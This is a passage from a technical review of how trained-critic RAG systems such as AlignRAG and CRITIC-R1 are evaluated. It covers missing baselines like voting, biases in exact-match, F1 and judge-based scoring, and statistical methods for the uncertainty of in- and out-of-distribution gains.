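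A vote among three drafts is therefore a reasonable baseline for either system. It needs no training, only a program that treats "Malfunkshun" and "the band Malfunkshun" as the same answer. It would be especially easy to add to CRITIC-R1, whose generator already samples its answers at random. Voting doesn't suit ASQA's paragraph-long answers, but the generator could read several drafts and choose one.

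Neither Wei and colleagues nor Xiao and colleagues report results for voting. Wei and colleagues compare AlignRAG with self-critique, which uses the same number of calls. With the 14-billion-parameter generator, self-critique uses more computation because its critic is then the larger model. That comparison is fair on computation, but it doesn't show whether voting over three independent drafts would do better than either loop. Voting could plausibly match AlignRAG's ID gain of 3 to 5 points over plain RAG. It is unlikely to match the OOD gain, which is about 16 points with the 7-billion-parameter generator.

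Other work also omits the vote. *Self-Correcting RAG* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has a model explore many partial answers and rewards those that the passages support. This search raised average exact match over six datasets from 25.8% to 31.2%, and choosing better passages without the search gave 34.5%. The main comparison includes eleven other methods but no vote, so some of the 5.4-point gain from the search could come simply from generating more answers.

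### AlignRAG's competitors

Wei and colleagues highlight an average of 62.8% for AlignRAG against 48.1% for Self-RAG on the five training datasets. They copied the Self-RAG scores from the InstructRAG paper. Self-RAG's average comes from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model released in 2023, while AlignRAG's comes from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model released in 2024. The Qwen model scores 59.2% without any critic, so about 11 of the 15 points between the two systems are there before any critique.

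The closest match in the copied results is Self-RAG on Llama 3 8B, at 48.0%. Plain RAG on Llama 3.1 8B beats it on all five datasets, by between 2 points (TriviaQA) and 19 points (Natural Questions). Self-RAG may also perform better than its copied scores suggest. It scored 54.7% on Natural Questions in Xiao and colleagues' rerun, compared with at most 46.4% in the copied results, though the scorers differ. More importantly for transfer, the copied results don't cover HotpotQA or SQuAD, so they can't show whether AlignRAG generalizes better than Self-RAG.

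InstructRAG is a stronger competitor, and Wei and colleagues ran it with the same generators as AlignRAG. The table gives AlignRAG's lead in points over self-critique and over InstructRAG:

| Generator | Over self-critique, ID | Over self-critique, OOD | Over InstructRAG, ID | Over InstructRAG, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.8 | 11.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.1 | 10.5 | 1.1 | 5.8 |
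| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.8 | 13.7 | 0.2 | −0.9 |

AlignRAG's average OOD lead is 12 points over self-critique, the comparison featured in the abstract, but only about 2 points over InstructRAG. Wei and colleagues favor the first comparison because AlignRAG and self-critique both work after the draft exists, while InstructRAG changes the generator. That reason applies only to a developer who can't train the generator. Neither comparison suggests much overfitting, since the average lead is larger on OOD data in both.

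### Is the plain baseline too weak?

AlignRAG's plain RAG scores with the 7-billion-parameter generator, 18.5% on HotpotQA and 9.0% on SQuAD, are low enough to suggest that a weak baseline accounts for part of its large OOD gains. Two other studies report plain RAG on HotpotQA in broadly similar conditions:

| Study | Generator | Documents searched | Scoring | Plain RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Wikipedia | Match with the reference answer | 18.5% |
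| Xiao and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Wikipedia, 2018 copy | Language-model judge | 32.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | Probably Qwen2.5 7B | 9,811 passages | Exact match | 25.8% |

Xiao and colleagues' result is the better match because they also used the e5-base-v2 retriever and five passages. The main known difference is the scoring. A judge accepts correct answers in unexpected wording, which could account for some of the 14-point gap.

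A more generous judge probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because it should also have raised the plain RAG scores on other datasets. The two studies agree closely on TriviaQA (73.2% for Wei and colleagues, 74.1% for Xiao and colleagues) and ASQA (42.8% for both), and Wei and colleagues' baseline is 15 points higher on Natural Questions and 19 points higher on PopQA. Different retrievers and test questions affect these comparisons, but Wei and colleagues' baseline falls well behind only on HotpotQA, the one dataset where both studies used the same retriever.

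The comparison with Xu and colleagues is rougher. Exact match is stricter than most scoring rules, which makes their 25.8% harder to reach, but they searched fewer than 10,000 passages, which is much easier than searching Wikipedia.

Xiao and colleagues' baseline isn't especially strong either. They put the passages in front of the question with no further instructions, and the same model scored slightly higher without the passages, at 33.9%. But AlignRAG only matches their plain RAG after critique, at 33.7%, so on balance its HotpotQA baseline looks weak. If a better setup had raised the drafts' score to 30%, the 15-point gain on HotpotQA could have shrunk to about 4 points, unless the critic also improved the better drafts.

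The drafting prompt may be part of the problem. The prompt used to generate the critic's training rationales included a warning that a question might need intermediate analysis and a request for "a concise conclusion". The drafting prompt printed for use at inference contains neither, so the critic may be supplying instructions the generator should have had from the start, as in the concept-writing task. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because plain RAG did well on the training datasets. Wei and colleagues could check by adding the missing instructions to the drafting prompt and rescoring their outputs and Xiao and colleagues' with the same program.

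SQuAD is harder to judge because neither of the other studies tested on it. An untrained 72-billion-parameter critic doubled the score to 18.2%, which suggests that many of the missing answers didn't require critique training, though some may have come from the larger model's memory.

### AlignRAG with a smaller critic

When Xiao and colleagues ran AlignRAG themselves, it did surprisingly badly. The first three columns of scores below use their language-model judge, and the last gives AlignRAG's published score with the 7-billion-parameter generator:

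| Test set | Plain RAG | Search-R1 generator alone | AlignRAG, rerun | AlignRAG, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 45.1% | 51.6% | 35.4% | 65.9% |
| HotpotQA | 32.5% | 48.6% | 43.6% | 33.7% |
| TriviaQA | 74.1% | 75.0% | 41.2% | 77.8% |
| ASQA | 42.8% | 48.7% | 34.2% | 48.9% |
| PopQA | 44.6% | 66.1% | 47.3% | 68.4% |

On three of the five datasets, the rerun of AlignRAG scored below plain RAG. A critic can lower scores that much, but the rerun may not have reproduced AlignRAG faithfully. Xiao and colleagues replaced the original 8-billion-parameter critic with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and don't say whether they trained it to write AlignRAG's critiques.

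Without knowing whether the critic was trained, and on what data, nobody can label the rerun's test sets as in-distribution or out-of-distribution. If the critic had no training, every dataset is new to it. If it was trained on AlignRAG's data, HotpotQA is out-of-distribution and the other four are in-distribution. If it was trained on Xiao and colleagues' HotpotQA examples, only HotpotQA is in-distribution.

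The paper also describes the generator in two ways. In one passage it is a Search-R1 checkpoint, but in another all generation methods use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that checkpoint was trained from. The F1 scores suggest that the rerun used the checkpoint. On Natural Questions, the rerun scored 49.7, close to the checkpoint's 51.4 and far above plain RAG's 9.6. But a different answer format could also have raised the rerun's score, because F1 heavily penalizes long answers.

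The scores themselves are hard to reconcile. On TriviaQA, the rerun had an F1 of 71.1 but a judged accuracy of only 41.2%. Even if every answer judged correct had a perfect F1, the answers judged wrong would need to average

$$\frac{71.1-41.2}{100-41.2}\times 100 \approx 51$$

so the supposedly wrong answers would still have about half their words in common with the reference. For the Search-R1 generator, accuracy and F1 on TriviaQA are almost identical, at 75.0% and 74.9. A third measure, based on similarity in meaning, places the rerun close to plain RAG, which writes long answers. One possibility is that the F1 program read only the short final answer, while the judge read something longer. By F1, the rerun beats CRITIC-R1 on HotpotQA, 47.1 to 46.3.

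If the rerun's drafts came from the Search-R1 checkpoint, AlignRAG lowered accuracy by 5 points on HotpotQA and by an average of 21 on the other four datasets. The *Self-Refine* baseline, which involves no critique training, also lost more on the other datasets, 23 points compared with 12 on HotpotQA. Both methods were probably hurt more outside HotpotQA by something in the setup they share, which could easily be mistaken for AlignRAG's critic overfitting to HotpotQA. According to the appendix, every feedback method used the 3-billion-parameter critic. If that includes *Self-Refine*, a smaller model was correcting a larger one, and the baseline wasn't self-critique.

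### The case for a common setup

Xiao and colleagues say their approach makes the comparison "fair and reproducible". Every retrieval method searches the same documents with the same retriever and receives five passages. The critics share a base model, and all outputs go through the same answer extraction, scoring and judge. The researchers didn't tune retrieval separately for each dataset. This setup avoids the problem with the copied Self-RAG scores, where readers could mistake the benefit of a newer generator for that of a better method.

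Zhao and colleagues rebuilt four training methods for search agents in one codebase because published results differed in documents, rewards and prompts all at once. The ranking of the methods changed when they repaired the document collection, which suggests that comparing scores from different papers would be unreliable.

Their results also show that a setup shared by every method can still favor one of them. When every method used the Qwen3-8B model and its native tool-call format, Search-R1 came first with an average of 49.5%. When every method used Search-R1's own format instead, Search-R1 fell to last place with 42.4%, and GiGPO came first with 45.4%. Another method, IGPO, ranged from 49.1% with Qwen3-8B to 29.7% with an older base model.

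A 3-billion-parameter critic could be a similar case, because CRITIC-R1's four short fields may suit a small model better than AlignRAG's long critique and rewritten answer. The developer can first reproduce the published system with its own critic, generator and retrievers, check that the scores roughly match the published ones, and then move it to the common setup one component at a time. If accuracy on Natural Questions drops sharply when the 3-billion-parameter critic replaces the original, the critic's size is a likely cause. A sharp drop when only the scoring program changes comes from the scoring rather than the method.

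### Step-by-step prompting and reasoning models

Asking the generator to reason step by step before it answers costs much less than a refinement loop. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, compared this with eleven self-correction methods on a benchmark they call CorrectBench, and describe it as competitive in both accuracy and efficiency. Their results, averaged over several models, support this on some datasets only:

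| Dataset | Basic prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Average of self-correction methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 80.8% | 83.3% | 83.5% |
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 92.0% | 85.0% |
| MATH | 75.1% | 72.6% | 80.2% |
| GPQA | 18.6% | 16.5% | 31.3% |

Step-by-step prompting matched the average correction method on HotpotQA and did much better on GSM8K, but it scored below the basic prompt on five of the seven datasets. A developer should therefore try both prompts and use whichever does better on the training datasets.

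The GPQA baseline may also be too weak. GPQA's science questions normally have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. If Tie and colleagues kept the options, the basic prompt did worse than guessing, perhaps because the models answered in a format the scorer couldn't read. Some of the large gain from self-correction could then come from fixing the format. Each dataset also has only about 100 questions, and the HotpotQA scores are far above those of the RAG pipelines, so the HotpotQA scores shouldn't be used as a benchmark for retrieval.

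Tie and colleagues conclude that self-correction adds little to reasoning models, which already check their work as they go. DeepSeek-V3, which they classify as a reasoning model, stayed close to its baseline on most datasets. But QwQ, another reasoning model, improved considerably on most of them, so the conclusion depends on the model. All the models they tested date from early 2025 or earlier.

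Results are mixed for newer models too. As described earlier, an untrained critic lowered Kimi K3's success on MuSiQue, but a critic trained on that task raised it. A fair single-pass baseline for a reasoning model gets as many reasoning tokens as the whole refinement loop uses.

### The minimum set of baselines

A study that reports an OOD gain from a trained critic needs at least the baselines below. "Partly" means the study ran the baseline on only some of its datasets or in a form that leaves doubts.

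| Baseline | Explanation it tests | AlignRAG | CRITIC-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same generator without passages | The answer comes from memory | Partly | Yes |
| Same generator and passages, with complete instructions | The critique repairs a weak prompt | Partly | Yes |
| Vote among drafts at equal cost | Extra computation causes the gain | No | No |
| Second attempt with a neutral comment | Any second attempt would help | No | No |
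| Same critic before training | The base model's ability causes the gain | Yes | Partly |
| Generator trained on the same examples | The data help without a critic | Partly | Partly |

For the neutral comment, the developer keeps the refinement prompt but replaces the critique with a fixed sentence such as "Check this answer against the passages." CRITIC-R1 needs this control because its refinement prompt tells the generator to solve the question from scratch. The untrained critic lowered accuracy, so a second attempt isn't enough to improve answers when the advice is bad, but it might be if the advice is merely harmless.

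Developers should run each baseline on every ID and OOD dataset, and choose its prompt and settings using the training datasets. They should put as much work into the baselines' prompts as into the critic's. A developer who can add only one baseline to the usual comparison with plain RAG should choose the vote, which requires no training and is missing from both main studies.

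## Scoring rules and statistical error

Even with strong baselines, a poor scoring rule can make transfer look worse than it is or hide a real loss. Using too few questions or datasets can leave the measured gain too uncertain to interpret.

### Four ways to score an answer

Scoring programs usually convert text to lower case and remove punctuation and articles before applying one of these rules:

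- Exact match gives full marks if the answer is identical to the reference answer, and zero otherwise.
- Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision $P$ is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, recall $R$ is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, and $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$.
- Answer-string inclusion gives full marks if the reference appears anywhere in the answer.
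- A language-model judge reads the question, the reference and the answer, then decides whether the answer is correct.

The reference answer to the Mother Love Bone question is "Malfunkshun". Three possible answers would score as follows:

| Answer | Exact match | F1 | Inclusion | Reliable judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunkshun. | 100% | 100% | 100% | Correct |
| Andrew Wood sang in Mother Love Bone, and his earlier band was Malfunkshun. | 0% | 14% | 100% | Correct |
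| The band was Pearl Jam, whose guitarist Stone Gossard compiled an album by Malfunkshun. | 0% | 15% | 100% | Incorrect |

The correct sentence has 13 words after clean-up and only one matches, so its precision is 1/13 and its recall is 1. The wrong sentence gets a slightly higher F1 because it is one word shorter.

### Longer answers and false gains

If the draft were just "Pearl Jam" and the revision were the last sentence in the table, the inclusion score would rise from 0% to 100%. The revision gives the same wrong answer but also mentions the right band while discussing the evidence.

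AlignRAG may be vulnerable to this. Wei and colleagues report "accuracy" on every dataset except ASQA, and in the studies they cite for this measure, an output is correct if it contains the reference text. They prompt the model for an explanation rather than a short answer and, at the refinement step, for a better explanation. Suppose, hypothetically, that revision accidentally adds the reference text to 10% of wrong drafts. With the 7-billion-parameter generator, about 43% of in-distribution drafts and 86% of out-of-distribution drafts are wrong, so this would add 4.3 points to the in-distribution gain and 8.6 to the out-of-distribution gain. The bias would make transfer look better than it is. The published results include neither answer lengths nor a second scoring rule that would reveal the true rate.

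Yes-or-no questions are especially risky. A program that searches for the letters "no" will also find them in "not", "known" and "another", so almost any paragraph passes when the reference answer is "no". Scoring only a short final answer avoids both problems.

An identity similar to one that Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, derive for confidence estimates shows when scoring errors distort a gain. Let $e$ be an answer's score minus its true correctness (1 or 0). Then

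$$\text{measured gain} - \text{true gain} = \text{average of } \left(e_{\text{revised}} - e_{\text{draft}}\right)$$

If the scorer is consistent, its errors on answers that refinement leaves unchanged cancel in the measured gain. Errors partly cancel when refinement changes the content of answers but not their form. If the scorer accepts a share $\alpha$ of right answers and $\beta$ of wrong ones, both before and after refinement, the measured gain is $(\alpha-\beta)$ times the true gain.

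Feng and colleagues had people check 141 answers to questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Exact match rejected 42% of the right answers and accepted none of the wrong ones, so a true gain of 5 points would be measured as 2.9. Inclusion rejected 17% of the right answers and accepted 8% of the wrong ones, so the same gain would be measured as 3.8.

### When the form of the answer changes

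The share of right answers that a scorer accepts can differ between datasets. Suppose a pipeline answers 60% of questions correctly on each of two datasets, and refinement added 5 points on each. One dataset expects short names, and exact match accepts 90% of the right answers. The other expects descriptions, and exact match accepts only 50%. Measured accuracy is then 54% and 30%, and the measured gains from refinement are 4.5 and 2.5 points. The study would report a 24-point drop in accuracy and a gain that is 2 points smaller, although the pipeline worked equally well on both.

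Something like this probably happened in the CRITIC-R1 experiments, where Xiao and colleagues scored every system by both F1 and a language-model judge:

| System | Natural Questions, F1 | Natural Questions, judged accuracy | TriviaQA, F1 | TriviaQA, judged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG | 50.9 | 54.7% | 10.1 | 68.0% |
| Plain RAG | 9.6 | 45.1% | 12.9 | 74.1% |
| Search-R1 | 51.4 | 51.6% | 74.9 | 75.0% |

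Between Natural Questions and TriviaQA, Self-RAG's F1 fell by 41 points while its judged accuracy rose by 13. Natural Questions is ID for the original Self-RAG model and TriviaQA is probably OOD, so F1 alone would suggest a severe failure to transfer. (The labels are uncertain here, because Xiao and colleagues may have rebuilt Self-RAG on a different model.)

Long answers probably explain this. If only the correct TriviaQA answers shared words with the references, those answers had an average F1 of about 15%, the same as a 25-word sentence that contains a two-word reference.

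The choice of scoring rule can also reverse a ranking. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave models HotpotQA questions with the passages supplied in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*. Mistral 7B beat the larger Mixtral 8x7B by 14.8% to 7.1% on exact match, but Mixtral won by 84.6% to 75.5% when a 72-billion-parameter model judged the answers.

Even the sign of the gain difference can depend on the measure. CRITIC-R1's gain on HotpotQA is smaller than its average out-of-distribution gain by 1.3 points in judged accuracy and 0.1 points in F1. Without ASQA, its F1 gain on HotpotQA is 1.2 points larger than the out-of-distribution average, which looks like mild overfitting.

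The ID average in AlignRAG mixes two measures. Wei and colleagues score ASQA with str-em, the share of the expected short answers (one for each reading of the question) that appear in the output. A response that covers one of three readings therefore scores one third. With the 7-billion-parameter generator, removing ASQA raises AlignRAG's ID average from 62.1% to 65.4% and its drop from 32.2 to 35.5 points. The ID gain only falls from 5.2 to about 5.0 points, so mixing the measures distorts the drop much more than the gain.

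### How reliable judges are on short answers

Language-model judges generally agree with people much better than word-matching rules do. When Ho and colleagues compared scorers with human verdicts on 1,288 answers, the correlation was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for F1, 0.65 for a 7-billion-parameter judge and 0.85 for the best judge. The best judge's correlation ranged from 0.72 to 0.95 depending on which model wrote the answers, so a judge validated on one model's answers may be less reliable on another's.

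Small judges can agree only weakly with human raters. *VākQA* (2026), a study of spoken factual questions in Telugu, found a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.57 for a 4-billion-parameter judge and 0.81 for a 12-billion-parameter one. A 27-billion-parameter judge did no better, at 0.80.

Recent large judges reach roughly 90% agreement or higher. *ListQA* (2026) reports 92.8% agreement on 3,313 short list items. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), the judge agreed with human annotators on 90% to 93% of answers from four frontier models. It overstated every model's score by 0.9 to 2.0 points. Because this bias is similar across models, it mostly cancels when two systems are compared, though it could still matter for a gain of one point.

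Most judges rely on the reference answers, which can be incomplete or out of date. Feng and colleagues tested judges on a second set of answers, in which they estimate that about 30% of those marked wrong in the original dataset were factually right. A judge given only the references gave correct answers an average score of 0.80 and wrong answers 0.03. Outdated references are a particular problem for RAG with newer documents. If refinement replaces an outdated answer with the current one, the judge may count the answer as spoiled.

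Judges are also better at ranking systems than at marking individual answers, as *CUS-QA* (2025) found for automatic scoring in general. Counts of corrected and spoiled answers depend on individual verdicts, so judging errors distort them more than they distort the gain. Suppose refinement really corrects 5% of all answers and spoils 3%, and the judge makes independent mistakes on 7% of drafts and 7% of revisions. The measured figures would be about 10.3% corrected and 8.6% spoiled. The measured gain would fall only from 2.0 to 1.7 points, but the measured share of spoiled answers would be nearly triple the true one. Developers can remove most of these false changes by reusing the draft's verdict whenever the final answer stays the same.

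Xiao and colleagues don't name their judge or report a comparison with human verdicts. People could check its verdicts by marking 200 changed answers from each dataset without knowing which came from the draft. Unchanged answers don't need marking because they can't affect the gain.

### The standard error of a gain

A test set is a sample of the questions it could have contained, and another sample would have produced a somewhat different gain. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. When two systems answer the same questions, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating the standard error from the difference between their scores on each question.

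For refinement, that difference is +1 if the answer was corrected, −1 if it was spoiled and 0 otherwise. Let $b$ and $d$ be the shares of all answers corrected and spoiled. The average difference is $b-d$, the gain, and the average squared difference is $b+d$. For $n$ questions, the standard error is therefore

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{b+d-(b-d)^2}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With $b=5\%$ and $d=3\%$, the standard error is 0.33 points for the 7,405 HotpotQA questions and 0.92 points for the 948 ASQA questions. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so for a gain of 2 points it would run from 1.4 to 2.6 on HotpotQA and from 0.2 to 3.8 on ASQA. On a company's test set of 200 questions, the margin would be ±3.9 points.

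Pairing each draft with its revision on the same question reduces the standard error from 2.3 points to 0.92. The larger figure assumes two separate samples of 948 questions, with accuracy near 50%.

The ID and OOD questions are separate samples, so the standard error of the difference between the two gains is $\sqrt{0.33^2+0.92^2}\approx 0.97$ points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±1.9 points. A study that measured a 2-point gain on both datasets could not rule out a true OOD gain close to zero. Detecting a true difference of 2 points between the gains with 80% probability would take about 3,100 questions from each dataset.

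The margin also depends on how many answers change. The published correction figures for CRITIC-R1 are inconsistent, so this table gives the 95% margin for two possible shares of changed answers (corrected and spoiled together):

| Test set | Questions | Gain (points) | Margin if 8% change | Margin if 30% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 7,405 | 2.0 | ±0.6 | ±1.2 |
| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 5.9 | ±0.9 | ±1.8 |
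| TriviaQA | 17,944 | 1.3 | ±0.4 | ±0.8 |
| ASQA | 948 | 2.9 | ±1.8 | ±3.5 |
| PopQA | 14,267 | 3.1 | ±0.5 | ±0.9 |

Only the ASQA gain could plausibly be due to the choice of questions. A study that tests many datasets will sometimes find a gain by chance. With five independent tests at the 5% level and no real effect, the probability of at least one false positive is about 23%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes standard corrections for this.

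These margins assume the questions are independent. SQuAD has several questions about each paragraph, and a retriever that misses the paragraph may fail on all of them. Miller gives a formula that accounts for these clusters. Using it on DROP, another reading dataset with several questions per passage, made the standard error about three times as large.

Other choices, such as the prompt and the judge, also add uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If that applied here, the ±1.9 points would become roughly ±3.2 to ±4.8.

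### The paired bootstrap

The paired bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by simulation. A developer takes these steps:

1. Draw $n$ questions at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and keep each question's draft score and revised score together.
2. Calculate the gain on this sample.
3. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the gains as the interval.

To bootstrap a gain difference, the developer resamples the ID and OOD sets separately and subtracts the gains each time. For SQuAD, the developer should draw whole paragraphs or whole articles instead of single questions. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, where the formula gives nearly the same answer. The bootstrap is more useful for ratios such as the correction rate, because the number of wrong drafts also varies between samples.

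### Repeated answers and training runs

Language models can answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this variation from the variation due to the choice of questions, and finds that the variation in answers is usually larger when comparing models. Running the whole pipeline several times on each question and averaging the scores can therefore narrow the confidence interval considerably. But the spread between those runs doesn't include the error due to the choice of questions, because every run uses the same ones.

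Repeated answers also can't show how much the result depends on one lucky training run. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Xiao and colleagues report results from several independently trained critics. A developer would measure this by retraining the critic with different random seeds (which control the starting weights and the order of the examples) and calculating the gain difference for each critic. Taking the difference within each run helps because a good run may raise both gains.

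A few runs are rarely enough to show whether a small difference is real. If three critics had gain differences of 1, 2 and 3 points, the average would be 2, with a 95% interval of −0.5 to 4.5. For small improvements, Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, recommends a strict test that calculates how often randomly reversing the signs of the differences would produce an average at least as large in either direction. Three runs have only eight combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/8, or 0.25. Du found no significant gain in any three-run experiment, but the test could not have detected one with so few runs. It needs at least six runs to produce a p-value below 0.05.

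### Thousands of questions, two domains

Testing AlignRAG on more questions from HotpotQA and SQuAD would measure its gains on those two datasets more precisely, but would provide almost no information about how much the gain varies between datasets. A prediction of the gain on a new dataset would still be based on a sample of only two datasets.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a model in which each cluster of questions has its own random effect. Treating each dataset as a cluster, the standard error of an average gain over $K$ datasets satisfies

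$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\tau^2}{K} + \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{SE}_k^2$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true gain between datasets and $\text{SE}_k$ is the standard error on dataset $k$. Adding questions shrinks only the second term.

With AlignRAG's 7-billion-parameter generator, the gains over plain RAG were 15.2 points on HotpotQA and 17.1 on SQuAD. The average is about 16 points, but with only two datasets, the 95% interval is 4 to 28. CRITIC-R1's average gain over four out-of-distribution datasets is 3.3 points. Its margin is about ±0.5 if only the questions vary, assuming 8% of answers change, but ±3.0 if the datasets vary too. The AlignRAG interval and the ±3.0 margin treat the datasets as a random sample of domains, which is optimistic because all of them use Wikipedia.

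Pooling can hide this problem. In *CA-RAG*, Kumar, Kshirsagar and Ryan (2026) tested a retrieval method for drafting legal agreements in finance, healthcare and education, using three models and three runs of each. A paired bootstrap over all the results showed a significant improvement over standard RAG, but the improvement averaged over the models was 2.3 points in finance, 0.3 in healthcare and 0.7 in education. When the three domains are treated as the sample, the average improvement is 1.1 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 3.6. The method may well help in finance, but these results give little basis for predicting its effect in a fourth domain.

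A study also has to decide how to average results across datasets. CRITIC-R1's OOD gain is 3.3 points if each dataset has equal weight, but 2.5 if each question does, because TriviaQA has almost half the questions and the smallest gain. The equal-dataset average is better for predicting performance on a new dataset, but it can be noisy because ASQA gets a quarter of the weight with less than 3% of the questions. The question-weighted average is appropriate only if users' questions will come from the datasets in the same proportions. A report is most useful when it lists each dataset's gain, number of questions and interval, so that readers can apply their own weights.
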